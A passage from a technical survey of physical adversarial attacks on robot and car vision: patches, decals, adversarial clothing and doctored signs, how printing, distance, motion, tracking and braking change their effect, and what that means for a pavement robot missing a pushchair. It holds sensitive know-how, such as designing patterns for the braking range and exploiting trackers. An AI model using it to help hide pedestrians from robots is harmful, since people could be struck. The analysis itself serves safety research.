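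These figures are for the best of thousands of positions. A more realistic attacker would have to choose one without trying them all. Kimhi and colleagues used a separate segmentation network to find where the object was most recognisable and put the patch there. With a patch designed to be classified as a plate, this succeeded 46% of the time on ResNet-50, compared with 39% for random positions and 32% for the best of four fixed positions. Part of the gain surely comes from covering the object, which an ordinary sticker would also do.

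A patch usually can do the most damage to a convolutional segmentation network when it is in the centre of the picture, because it lies within the receptive fields of the most pixels there. Position matters less for transformers. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, moved an attacked square from the centre to the bottom-left corner and found that the transformers' losses hardly changed.

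As a robot drives past a poster, the poster's image grows and moves across the frame, passing through positions where the attack is strong and others where it is weak. An attacker who relies on one exact position may therefore cause an error in only a few frames.

### Are transformers easier to attack?

Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer SegFormer with 12 convolutional networks on Cityscapes. They first tested ordinary disturbances by dividing each image into tiles and altering about half of them at random. With medium-strength noise, the two transformers had accuracies of 54.0% and 60.2% inside the noisy tiles, while the best convolutional network reached 42.4%. The transformers also kept more of their accuracy in the untouched tiles, probably because they can use information from clean regions anywhere in the image.

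The advantage was less clear for other disturbances. With medium-strength artificial snow, the convolutional network DeepLabV3 with MobileNet was the most accurate inside the altered tiles, at 32.1%, against 27.9% for the better transformer. With strong brightening, which loosely resembles patches of sunlight, the better transformer led by only 66.0% to 64.8%. A robot maker worried about chance patterns of light would therefore gain little from choosing SegFormer over the best convolutional network in this test.

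The networks' ranking reversed under attack. The attack changed the pixels in a 100-by-100-pixel square at the centre of each image by at most 6% of the brightness range. SegFormer's accuracy outside the square fell from 0.73 to 0.25, and to 0.17 with changes of up to 13%. DeepLabV3 with ResNet, another convolutional network, lost much less accuracy.

Unlike a printed patch, the attack adds faint noise to whatever the square already shows, and the program computes new noise for every picture. This noise is weaker than a patch but is tailored to the exact scene.

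The 0.25 also combines three attacks on the same square, counting a pixel as wrong if any of them mislabels it. The first is designed to mislabel as many pixels as possible, the second focuses on those that are still correct, and the third on those that both earlier attacks failed to change. For example, if the three attacks mislabel 40, 30 and 15 pixels out of 100, with no overlap, the combined accuracy is 15%, although the strongest single attack leaves 60% of the pixels correct.

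No single pattern achieved the 0.25, and a camera can only record one pattern at a time. With squares of 200 by 200 pixels, for example, a single attack removed about 60% of SegFormer's accuracy, while five combined attacks removed about 95%. The combined score helps identify which pixels an attacker could change, but it greatly overstates what one attack would do to a robot's map.

Other experiments do not support a simple ranking. In tests by Shekhar and colleagues, SegFormer lost 45% of its mIoU to the patch made for it, but the convolutional BiSeNetV2 lost 56%. Nesti and colleagues used a patch covering 8.6% of the image to reduce the mIoU of PSPNet, a convolutional network that pools information from the whole picture, from 0.67 to 0.01.

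The aerial study by Shrestha and colleagues compared two otherwise similar networks, the convolutional ConvNeXt and Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows. At first the decal hid only 0.5% of vehicles from Swin, hardly more than an ordinary decal did. The team then found that the program computing the decal had failed to make progress. After they corrected it, the decal hid 5.9% of vehicles from Swin and 16.2% from ConvNeXt. These are single runs, but they show that a low success rate can reflect a poor attack instead of a robust network.

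A network's vulnerability to patches may depend more on how far it spreads information across the picture than on which family it belongs to. SegFormer and PSPNet both use distant context and both can fail badly, whereas Swin's limited windows may have protected it. BiSeNetV2's large loss does not fit this explanation well, so a robot maker would still have to test attacks on the particular network it plans to use.

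### What a lower score means for a pedestrian

None of these studies reports how many pedestrians the networks missed. A fall in IoU can come from very different errors. Suppose a picture contains ten pedestrians of 1,000 pixels each:

| What the network labels as pedestrian | IoU | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of each person's pixels | 0.40 | 0 |
| Four people completely, and nothing of the other six | 0.40 | 6 |
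| All ten people, plus 15,000 pixels of wall | 0.40 | 0 |

A robot would probably stop for all ten people in the first case, and in the third it would also stop for people who are not there. Only in the second case would someone be missing from the robot's map. Any mixture of the three could explain the fall from 0.65 to 0.26 on DDRNet, but extra pedestrians are an unlikely cause because the attack pushed pedestrian pixels towards other labels.

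The average over all classes is even less informative. OmniPatch lowered PIDNet-L's mIoU by 0.15. With 19 classes, a drop of that size could come from losing three of them almost completely, such as fence, wall and lorry. Losing every pedestrian would lower the mIoU by only 0.045 if the pedestrian class had scored 0.85 before.

Untargeted attacks, which are designed to cause any error, also tend to favour large classes. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues found in one example that an attack on all classes produced nearly the same output as an attack on road alone, probably because road covers so much of the image. Shekhar and colleagues describe false areas of pavement or fence appearing in the middle of the road, which could make a car brake or swerve. In the aerial study, Shrestha and colleagues tried an untargeted decal that hid no vehicles but made the network label slightly more of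 the background as vehicle. For a robot, untargeted patches may therefore cause more needless stops than collisions.

Even the targeted evidence mostly concerns larger objects. When Nakka and Salzmann attacked moving objects in 2019, they used only the 150 of 500 Cityscapes validation images in which vehicles covered more than 8% of the picture. That makes the pedestrian results by Rossolini and colleagues unusually relevant, but the networks they attacked are now several years old, and they computed the patches with full access to those networks. The patches in later work on transfer between networks are designed to cause errors of any kind. Nobody in these studies has computed a patch to hide pedestrians from a network the attacker has never had access to.

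None of the studies tested pushchairs. Cordts and colleagues left them out of the Cityscapes scoring, so a patch could make a network miss every pushchair in the dataset without changing any of the results above. Researchers could test pushchairs on the existing images, but they would first have to pick them out by hand from the catch-all class.

A pushchair might be easier to hide than an adult. In the six-pixel example, the patch had to outweigh all the evidence for an obstacle, and there is less evidence to outweigh when a network has learned little about pushchairs. An adult holding the handle could partly compensate by providing useful context, as the rider does for the motorcycle.

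## Do printed patches and camouflage still work in the physical world?

Printed patterns can hide a person in front of a real camera from a detector, but many patterns that work on a screen have little effect when printed. Success depends mostly on how large the pattern appears in the image and on whether the attacker knew the detector's network.

### What a pattern loses on the way to the camera

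Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Shrestha and colleagues measured the colour error for their vehicle decals by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The printed colours were on average 46% less saturated than requested. The median error was 14.4 on a scale where people barely notice a difference of 1.

The team then computed some decals using only printable colours and others using an evenly spaced set of screen colours. In simulation, the printable decals were clearly better at hiding vehicles from three of six segmentation networks, including a small SegFormer (14.7% of vehicles against 10.6%), but clearly worse against two of four detectors. An attacker who first measures which colours the printer can produce may therefore lose little effectiveness. The loss was far greater when a 1.2-metre decal also had to avoid fine detail and resemble a plain cargo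 marking, which cut its success rate against SegFormer from 4.2% to 0.1%.

The six-pixel classifier shows why blur can weaken a patch more than dull ink does. The computed patch uses pure black and white (0 and 1) and gives a score of −1.7. Ink and daylight might turn those values into 0.10 and 0.85, which raises the score to −1.2, still well on the "pavement" side. If blur then mixes the two pixels, both become 0.475 and the score rises to 0.3, so the object counts as an obstacle again, as it did with the plain grey sticker.

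Distance has a similar effect because it leaves fewer pixels for the pattern. For a flat object that faces the camera,

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance

The simulated camera in the decal study records 1280 by 720 pixels with an 84-degree horizontal field of view, so its focal length is 711 pixels. A square sticker 30 cm wide would appear as follows.

| Distance | Width in the image | Pixels covered | Share of the image |
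|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 107 pixels | about 11,400 | 1.2% |
| 5 m | 43 pixels | about 1,800 | 0.2% |
| 10 m | 21 pixels | about 450 | 0.05% |

The universal patches in the digital street tests mostly covered 1.9% to 8.6% of the picture. The sticker covers 1.9% at 1.6 metres and 8.6% at about 75 centimetres. Its fine detail is lost at a distance. If the pattern has 256 by 256 coloured cells, the camera averages about 36 of them into each pixel at 5 metres.

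Shrestha and colleagues measured the effect of distance in simulation. They counted a vehicle as hidden if the network found it without the decal but its IoU fell below 50% with the decal. In views from almost directly above, a 2-metre printable decal hid 69.1% of vehicles from SegFormer at 19 to 30 metres, 18.2% at 30 to 40 metres and 3.6% beyond 50 metres. The decal covered the same share of the vehicle at every height, because both shrank in the image together.

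The decal was about 47 to 75 pixels wide in the nearest range and less than 29 in the farthest. A 30 cm sticker appears that wide at roughly 3 to 4.5 metres and beyond 7.5 metres, respectively. If a sticker on a pushchair weakened at the same pixel widths, it would work mainly within the last few metres of a robot's approach.

A flat patch also looks narrower when viewed at an angle, and at 60 degrees it appears half as wide. The simulated decal hid 28.9% of vehicles when the camera was within 10 degrees of face-on, 7.4% at 30 to 40 degrees and none beyond 60 degrees. Lighting mattered less, as the decal hid 17.4% of vehicles in the morning, 11.8% at midday and 10.8% in the evening. However, the simulated weather was always clear.

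The simulated camera also stood still, so its images had no motion blur. Suppose a robot with the same camera turns at 45 degrees per second. With an exposure of 1/50 of a second, which is plausible at dusk, each point smears across about 11 pixels. That would erase most of the detail in a sticker 43 pixels wide. In bright sun, an exposure of 1/1000 of a second would smear each point by only half a pixel.

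The camera's processing also changes the pattern. Automatic exposure and colour balance depend on the whole scene, so a bright sky behind the patch can make it look darker in the image. Noise reduction and compression remove fine texture. An attacker can imitate these steps when computing the patch, but has to either guess a particular robot's settings or accept a weaker pattern designed for a range of settings.

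### Posters and decals in front of a real camera

In 2022 Rossolini and colleagues tested a printed attack on segmentation in a real street. They drove through their city with an action camera on the dashboard, used 1,000 of the images to compute a patch against ICNet, and printed the patch as a 1 by 2 metre poster. They then filmed the poster while moving towards it.

To isolate the pattern's effect, the researchers ran the network twice on each frame, once as recorded and once with the poster painted over in white, and compared the labels of the pixels outside the poster. In the more distant frames, fewer than 15% of those labels differed. The effect grew as the camera came closer, but labels far from the poster did not change. A poster with a random pattern did not cause this effect.

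The experiment shows that a printed pattern can change a segmentation network's labels on a real street. However, the team tested only one short sequence, on a network they knew fully, and obtained neither a success rate nor a result for pedestrians. They explained that large rigid prints are expensive and that traffic makes such filming dangerous.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their decal, put it on two die-cast toy vehicles and photographed them from above, with and without the decal. A toy photographed from proportionally closer fills as many pixels as a full-sized vehicle farther away. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 matched the distances in the simulation, and the decal did not hide the vehicle from RetinaNet, a convolutional detector, in any of them. At closer range, only two pairs were usable. The decal succeeded in one, lowering the detector's confidence from 0.57 to 0.36.

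The 21 failures are limited evidence that the decal works less well in the physical world than in simulation. They put its true success rate below 13.3% with 95% confidence, which doesn't rule out the simulated rate of 12.1%. At that rate, 21 independent trials would all fail about 7% of the time. But the photographs show only seven different poses, so the trials may not be independent. Seven independent trials would all fail about 40% of the time.

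The team could not test segmentation on the toys, because SegFormer outlined the vehicles well enough without a decal in only 5 of the 24 photographs. Their segmentation results therefore all come from simulation, where the printable decal removed 11.1% of the visible vehicle pixels under it and 1.9% of those outside it. Much of the reason for this weak effect was that the decal had to work on every vehicle, as was also true of the decals without printing limits. In a comparison on 24 simulated pictures, printable decals made for one picture each removed 26.2% of the vehicle pixels outside their own area, and the universal one removed 3.0%.

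Much of the universal decal's success may come from covering the vehicle rather than from its computed pattern. The decal hid 12.7% of vehicles from SegFormer, and a plain grey square of the same size hid 8.2%. An ordinary cargo marking hid only 0.1%, perhaps because the network classifies such markings as part of a vehicle. If the decal were compared only with the cargo marking, nearly all of its effect would appear to come from the pattern.

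If this result holds for pushchairs, a universal sticker on the hood would mainly affect how the model labels the hood, and the wheels, frame and child would still provide evidence of an obstacle. It may well not hold, because the camera in the decal study looks straight down on flat roofs, which are most of what it sees of each vehicle. A camera on the pavement would see a pushchair's curved hood and open frame, with the background visible through the frame.

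Other aerial tests of printed patches give mixed results. Shrestha and colleagues cite two in which patches were much less effective in physical conditions, and one in which patches on and around real cars worked against an overhead detector.

### Clothing and full-body patterns

Clothing gives an attacker a much larger surface than a sticker, but fabric folds, bodies differ and the wearer may turn away from the camera. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested a printed patch worn on the body, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and from straight ahead, and less well from 30 degrees to either side. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since 18 successes, for example, would be compatible with a true rate from 68% to 99%.

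Some earlier patterns worked only when the camera was 3 to 6 metres away and within about 30 degrees of head-on, according to *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026). Newer methods widen this range by wrapping the pattern around a 3D model of a clothed person and optimising it over views from all sides.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, used this approach to make a printed shirt and trousers. At each step of the calculation, they randomly shifted the pattern by up to a tenth of its size to allow for tailoring errors and different body shapes. In digital tests, patterns made without these shifts lost more of their effect when the fabric was slightly out of place.

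Two actors wore the clothes and turned in circles 4 metres from the camera. The team had full knowledge of the detector, Faster R-CNN, which missed the actors in 96.09% of frames. When they walked towards the camera and away from it, the miss rate averaged 99.22% over all distances. The clothes still prevented detection in at least 64.84% of frames at 4 metres against each of the nine defences the team tried. Most defences worked best when the actor stood side-on, where the camera sees less of the fabric. Two defences improved markedly beyond 6 metres.

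These rates make it unlikely that printing alone ruins a pattern. But they come from only two people and, judging by the percentages, apparently 128 video frames, many of which would have looked alike. The test also used the usual 50% IoU threshold, so a detector that boxed only the wearer's head would count as missing the person.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, designed clothing that looks like ordinary camouflage. Their program builds the pattern from small tiles and adjusts both the tiles and their arrangement. In digital tests against ten detectors, including the recent YOLO26, the pattern succeeded 86.2% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for a smaller patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues. The team then made the clothing and reported that it also worked in the physical world, at various distances and angles and against various backgrounds. People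 may also be less likely to notice it than a brightly colored patch.

Researchers have also moved from patches to full coverage on vehicles. They compute patterns for the whole painted body so that some of the pattern faces the camera from every side. A pushchair with a patterned hood, seat and blanket would offer similar coverage, but its fabric folds differently whenever someone adjusts the hood or the child kicks the blanket, so the pattern would have to work in many arrangements.

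### Doctored traffic signs and production cars

The clothing experiments tested a detector on its own. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; NDSS security conference, 2025) tested complete products, using four car models from 2023 and 2024 from leading brands in the United States. The team put printed stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park, then drove towards the signs at 5 mph in bright sunshine.

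The stickers came from three published methods for making a sign undetectable. The team had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each pattern on two public networks. The methods, networks and signs that each car could recognise gave 30 combinations, each tested three times. The attack never worked in 28 of them. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar networks in the original papers.

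The other two combinations, both attacks on one car's stop sign recognition, worked in all three runs. One of those methods had a success rate of only 18.9% on unfamiliar networks in its original paper. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, had reportedly fooled a commercial car before, but it failed on all four cars in this test. Published rates were therefore a poor guide to which attack would work on which car.

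Wang and colleagues suggest that memory inside the cars explains part of the gap. They showed each car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are *m* such moments and the sticker works with probability *f* at each, independently, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

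*f* × *f* × … × *f* = *f*ᵐ

The team applied a version of this formula to printed stop signs, filming them outdoors and running the footage through public networks. The attacker knew the network in each case. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last row is an estimate for a car with memory at normal driving speeds.

| Distance to the sign | RP₂ (2018) | SIB (2019) | FTE (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
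| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| Average | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| With memory | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

RP₂ hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but a car that remembers earlier detections only has to recognise the sign once as it approaches. Unlike the roof decal, two of the three methods worked best at long range, where the sign appears small and gives the network less evidence for the sticker to counteract.

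The slow test speed probably helped the cars detect the sign. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at 5 mph, and less than 3 seconds at 25 mph. If the car had one chance per second to detect the sign, and the sticker had a 90% chance of preventing detection each time, the sign would stay hidden throughout 24% of slow approaches and 75% of faster ones.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without memory also resisted all six combinations tried on it, and the car that the stickers fooled had memory. Differences between the cars' networks and the public ones probably also contributed, but the team could not inspect the cars' software to check.

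The same memory makes false detections easier to cause, because the system keeps a sign after detecting it just once. On six unfamiliar public networks, Wang and colleagues estimated a success rate of 64.2% for the version of SIB that creates a false stop sign and 12.4% for the version that hides a real one. If a robot's software remembers obstacles in a similar way, attackers may find it easier to stop the robot with a phantom obstacle than to hide a parked pushchair from it, though a remembered position is less useful if the pushchair is moving.

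An older attack was more successful. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. However, the signs were designed to be misread rather than missed, and a test on one car is weak evidence about other cars.

### Weak attacks or protective conditions?

The car test could mean that attackers have not yet tried hard enough or that physical conditions protect the cars. In the same study, printed stop signs outdoors fooled networks that the attacker knew in 47.5% to 87.1% of frames, and unfamiliar public networks in about 39%. Allowing for memory lowered the 39% to an estimated 12.6%, not far above the 6.67% on the real cars. Sunlight and ink were present in all of these tests, so they cannot explain most of the drop, and the unfamiliar networks and the memory probably matter more.

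That partly supports the first reading. The three methods date from 2018 to 2022, and the team did not adapt them to the cars. An attacker who bought one of the cars and tried hundreds of stickers on it might do considerably better. A robot maker who uses a public network unchanged would give an attacker an even easier start.

Physical conditions offer some protection against small, flat patterns. The simulated decal lost most of its effect as it shrank to about 30 pixels or turned away from the camera. A full set of clothes avoids both problems at close range, which is why the clothing results are much stronger.

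| Printed test | What the camera saw | Attacker's knowledge of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossolini and colleagues, poster | A street, with a patch computed from car images | Full | Wrong labels near the poster |
| Shrestha and colleagues, decal | Toy vehicles from above | Full | 0 of 21 at the simulated distances |
| Zhang and colleagues, clothing | A person 4 m away | Full | Missed in 96.09% of frames |
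| Wang and colleagues, stickers | Road signs from production cars | None | 2 of 30 combinations worked |

None of these four tests used a robot or a camera mounted low, and the low viewpoint changes which patterns matter. If the camera from the sticker example is mounted level, half a metre above the ground, and a pedestrian wears a patch centred at 1.3 metres, the camera views the patch at an upward angle of 22 degrees from 2 metres away. At about 1.6 metres, the centre of the patch leaves the top of the picture, so a chest patch that works best at 1 to 1.5 metres would be mostly out of view at that range.

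A pattern on a pushchair seat would be roughly level with the robot's camera, so the robot would see it almost face-on. The pattern would stay in view and appear larger as the robot approached, until the robot was very close. Patterned trousers would also remain partly in view. Filming printed fabric on an empty pushchair from a robot's own camera would measure the pattern's effect directly and cost far less than the car experiments.

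## When does a missed object become a collision?

A missed object leads to a collision when the detector keeps missing it until the robot is too close to stop. One bad frame rarely matters, because the camera captures another a fraction of a second later. The risk depends on how many frames the robot gets before then and whether the same cause makes the detector miss the object in all of them.

### How many chances the robot gets

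A robot travelling at speed *v* covers some ground before its brakes act and some more while it slows down:

stopping distance = *v* × delay + *v*² / (2 × deceleration)

At 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², this is 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 metres. If a parked pushchair comes into view at 5 metres, the robot can travel 3.8 metres before it has to brake, which takes about 2.5 seconds. At 10 frames per second, the network gets about 25 chances to detect the pushchair. Speed changes this number dramatically:

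| Speed | Stopping distance | Frames before the robot must brake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m/s | 0.41 m | 61 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.2 m | 25 |
| 3 m/s | 3.9 m | 3 |

The robot also has fewer frames in which to detect a pushchair that is moving towards it. If a parent pushes it at 1.4 m/s and doesn't stop, it covers 1.8 metres while the robot reacts and brakes. The robot must therefore start braking when the two are 3 metres apart, which leaves 6 frames instead of 25. Adding a safety margin has a smaller effect, as a robot that must stop half a metre short of a parked pushchair still gets 22 frames.

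Even late detection can make a collision less severe. If the robot detects the parked pushchair at 0.9 metres, it still hits the pushchair, but at 0.95 m/s and with 40% of its original kinetic energy.

Some robots also have a remote operator. If the video link, the operator's reaction and the returning command together take 1.5 seconds, the robot needs 3 metres to stop, so the operator must already be watching when the pushchair appears. Most patches designed to fool a neural network would not hide a pushchair from a person, but camouflage might, especially in compressed video.

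Delays inside the software can also lead to collisions. *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, 2023) simulated a driverless shuttle overtaking another vehicle and delayed messages about the shuttle's own position. Short delays had little effect, but a one-second delay considerably increased collisions. Even without delays, the shuttle completed the manoeuvre without a safety violation in only 51.6% of runs, so it already had little safety margin.

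### Independent misses and lasting causes

Suppose that the network misses the pushchair in half of all frames. If each miss is independent of the others, like a coin toss, the chance of missing it in all 25 frames is

0.5²⁵ ≈ 3 in 100 million

If one lasting cause decides the outcome for the whole approach, the chance is 50%. Both robots would have the same 50% miss rate in a test on single photographs.

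As a real robot approaches an object, its misses are partly correlated from frame to frame. If the view changes enough every five frames to give the detector a new, independent 50% chance of seeing the object, the detector gets five chances in 25 frames and misses the object on all five about 3% of the time.

Camouflage causes lasting misses because the next frame shows the same grey fabric in front of the same grey concrete. A patch does too, because it stays on the pushchair and the attacker has usually optimised its average effect over a range of sizes and angles, so its successes cluster in consecutive frames. When the stripes on the hood happen to match a shadow, the miss is less likely to last, because a few centimetres of movement may separate them.

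A changing viewpoint can break camouflage if it puts a different background behind the pushchair. If the robot swerves half a metre to the left when the pushchair is 3 metres ahead and a wall is 2 metres behind it, the pushchair appears against a part of the wall 33 centimetres further to the right. This helps detection if a door or a poster begins there, but not if the concrete continues. A robot that drives straight at the pushchair sees almost the same strip of wall behind it all the way, although the pushchair's growing size gives the network more detail.

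Flat patches also often lose effect when the camera moves. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports this for cameras mounted on a robot arm's wrist, where perspective distorts the pattern. The team therefore computed textures for three-dimensional objects, combining coarse patterns that work from afar with finer ones that work close up, and these misled the arm's control network from changing viewpoints. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on a vehicle that exploits the changing view, so that a passing car's software places the vehicle further from its true position with each frame. Movement, which protects well against an attack prepared for one view, is therefore much weaker protection when the attacker has prepared for the whole approach.

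### What tracking adds and takes away

Many programs link detections across frames into tracks, each with an estimated position and speed, and plan the robot's path around these tracks rather than single detections. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, a 2019 paper by Jia, Lu and colleagues, describes two settings that control when tracks are created and deleted. The program creates a track only after it has detected an object in *H* frames in a row, which filters out false alarms. It deletes the track only after *R* frames in a row without a detection, so the track survives short gaps.

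The first rule can greatly reduce the protection that repeated frames offer. The table assumes 25 frames and independent misses in half of them:

| Detections in a row needed to create a track | Chance that no track forms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 100 million |
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 43% |

Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to set *H* to the number of frames captured in 0.2 seconds, which is two at 10 frames per second. Apollo, Baidu's open driving system, requires four. If the miss rate were 10% instead of 50%, a robot that needs four detections in a row would fail to form a track only about once in 10,000 approaches. A high *H* is therefore reasonable if the detector rarely misses objects, but dangerous if it often does.

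Once a track exists, it is hard to erase. Under the same recommendation, *R* is two seconds' worth of frames, or 60 frames at 30 per second. Even if an attack succeeds in 98% of frames, the chance of 60 successes in a row is only 30%, assuming independence. The robot in the example travels 3 metres in two seconds. If it detected the pushchair at 5 metres and then missed it in every frame, the track would expire at 2 metres, leaving only about five more frames before the robot had to brake. By then, a robot that had planned a path around the pushchair might be turning back towards it.

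Ordinary trackers typically drop an object within 3 seconds. A longer memory, which most of the production cars tested by Wang and colleagues have, would close this gap. But a robot that keeps every obstacle in memory for long will avoid places that people and pushchairs have already left.

An attacker can also exploit the robot's tracker. Jia and colleagues computed patches that erased an object's box and created a false one slightly to the side. The tracker attached the false box to the existing track and estimated that the object was moving away. On 20 video clips from a driving dataset, attacking three frames was enough for a success rate of nearly 100%, while attacks that only erased the box reached at most 25%. They computed the patches for particular frames, with full access to the detector, which is much easier than printing one pattern to use on a street.

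After such an attack, the real object stays missing until the program has again detected it in *H* frames, which takes 0.2 seconds at the recommended setting. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres and the robot travels 30 centimetres.

### What happened when researchers tested whole driving systems

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) greatly strengthened the case for judging attacks by what the vehicle does. They printed published patches that hide stop signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found the sign in each distance band. In a driving simulator, they then deleted detections at random to match those rates and ran the tracking, planning and braking software on the remaining detections.

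The most effective patch hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average, but none of the patches made the car run a stop sign in 10 runs at each speed from 25 to 35 mph. The patches worked mostly at long range, where the car did not yet need to react. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, one detector still found the patched sign in 90.4% of frames, which was more than enough for the tracker.

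Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patches around the braking distance. They optimized them for the distances at which a miss would matter, using each sign size as often as a camera would record it during an approach. The redesigned patches made the car run the sign in about 70% of runs on average. The timing of the misses mattered more than their number. Against the detector YOLOv5, the new patch hid the sign in 62.3% of frames and made the car run it every time at 35 mph, while the earlier patch hid the sign in 71.2% of frames but never made the car run it.

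The team also tested a patterned T-shirt designed to hide a pedestrian from detectors. The table shows averages across three detectors, with 10 runs for each detector at each speed.

| Speed | Collisions with the original T-shirt | Collisions with the redesigned one |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph | 53% | 93% |
| 35 mph | 80% | 97% |

These are among the few results that connect a patch on a person to a collision, though only in simulation and with an attacker who knows the detector. Speed had a strong effect, which favours slow robots. Distance favours them too, because both T-shirts hid the wearer in fewer than 7% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and the robot in the example makes all its decisions within 5 metres. However, an attacker who targeted robots would design the pattern for that range, and the printed clothes described earlier hid people from a detector in most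 frames at 4 metres.

Harder braking helped against the original stop-sign patch but not the redesigned one. At 35 mph, the original patch made the car run the stop sign in 20% to 50% of trials with gentle braking and two common tracker settings, and in none with hard braking. The redesigned patch still succeeded in at least 90% of trials with hard braking.

The simulation generates misses at random and independently of each other within each distance band, the same independence assumption that gave the figure of 3 in 100 million. This weakness matters for camouflage because if misses on a real approach come in long runs, the tracker will fail more often than the simulation predicts.

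Later tests show that other parts of the software can block an attack or let it through. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs in the CARLA driving simulator without changing their code. Patches on the road made all three stop, while random noise did not stop the one program on which the team tried it. Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane failed against two of the programs. The patches misled the networks, but a rule based on satellite positioning overrode the false direction, or the steering controller absorbed it. When the team switched off that rule, one program's car left its lane, but the other's did not.

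Such a rule does little to protect a pushchair on the robot's planned route. It corrects a robot that strays from that route but doesn't account for obstacles along the way, so a robot that had missed the pushchair would stay on course and hit it.

Some newer driving networks plan a path directly from camera images, so they have fewer separate checks. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested a simulated poster-like patch on four of them, using recorded driving scenes. On one recording, the patch raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planners and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third, while a random texture had no effect. These percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so each rise may amount to two extra collisions in twelve cases. Across a larger set of recordings, one planner came dangerously close to a collision 22.8% of the time with the patch and 4.9% without it.

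### Robots that steer from images

Much less evidence exists for mobile robots. The 2025 survey *Safety of Embodied Navigation* calls research on attacks against navigating robots and simulated agents "relatively limited".

*White-Box and Black-Box Adversarial Attacks to Obstacle Avoidance in Mobile Robots* (Rano and Christensen, 2023) is one of the few papers on obstacle avoidance itself, and its attacks do not involve a patch. The attacker is a second robot, which moves to disturb the sensor readings of a robot heading for a goal. One method calculates the attacker's movements from a full model of how the two robots interact, while the other learns them by trial and error without such a model. Both methods found successful attacks. The finding applies indirectly to a pushchair, since it shows that obstacle avoidance can fail because of how something moves, even when nothing about its appearance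 is deceptive.

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, attached patches to furniture in simulated homes. A simulated robot used the Mask R-CNN network to help it find a named object, such as a television. From 100 new viewpoints, the network failed to detect the television 19% of the time without a patch and 98% with one. The robot still reached the television in 60% of runs, down from 100%. Across six kinds of object, its success rate fell from 94.9% to 72.5%, though it did not fall for beds. Judging by the percentages, some objects probably had fewer than 20 runs, so the differences between objects are uncertain.

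An older method that repaints the whole object hid the television from 85% of viewpoints, but the robot still reached it every time. A robot that moves around a room collects many views, and a few good ones can be enough to detect an object. If the patched television had a 98.35% chance of staying hidden in each view, independently of the others, the robot would have about an even chance of detecting it at least once in 42 views.

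The hidden object in these tests was the one the robot was searching for, such as a television, so missing it only wasted time. A robot on a pavement that misses a pushchair can injure a child. It also passes each pushchair once and does not circle it to collect more views.

How often a robot reaches its goal is a poor measure of its safety. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examined simulated robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, with no attacker involved. The robot that reached its goal most often also had the highest rate of "dirty" successes, in which it hit something on the way. That rate was 41.7% by the simulator's collision signal and 6.4% by another definition, so a collision rate means little unless the tester says what counts as contact. *CARE* (2025) counted collisions separately from arrivals on three real mobile robots, but it also tested navigation without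 patches.

The clearest attack on a real wheeled robot is in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026). The team attacked an iRobot Create 3, a small round robot on a vacuum cleaner chassis, controlled by a diffusion policy. This network refines random numbers step by step into a short series of movements, guided by the camera image. The team computed four patches, one each to push the robot forward, backward, left and right, and a person switched between them while watching the robot.

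A single patch moved the real robot in the intended direction 74.5% to 97.3% of the time, depending on how the network generated its movements. The human operators steered it to targets of their choice in every trial by switching between patches. A patch that fails a quarter of the time is good enough for this because the attacker can correct the error with the next command, much as a robot can recover from an occasional miss when it has repeated chances to detect an obstacle.

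The attack needed far more access than putting up a poster would. The attackers knew the network's weights and digitally inserted patches covering a quarter of every image into the camera stream. Someone with that access could cause a collision, but could probably do so in simpler ways. Yin and colleagues measured whether the robot reached the attacker's target, but not whether it hit anything.

### Robot arms and vision-language-action models

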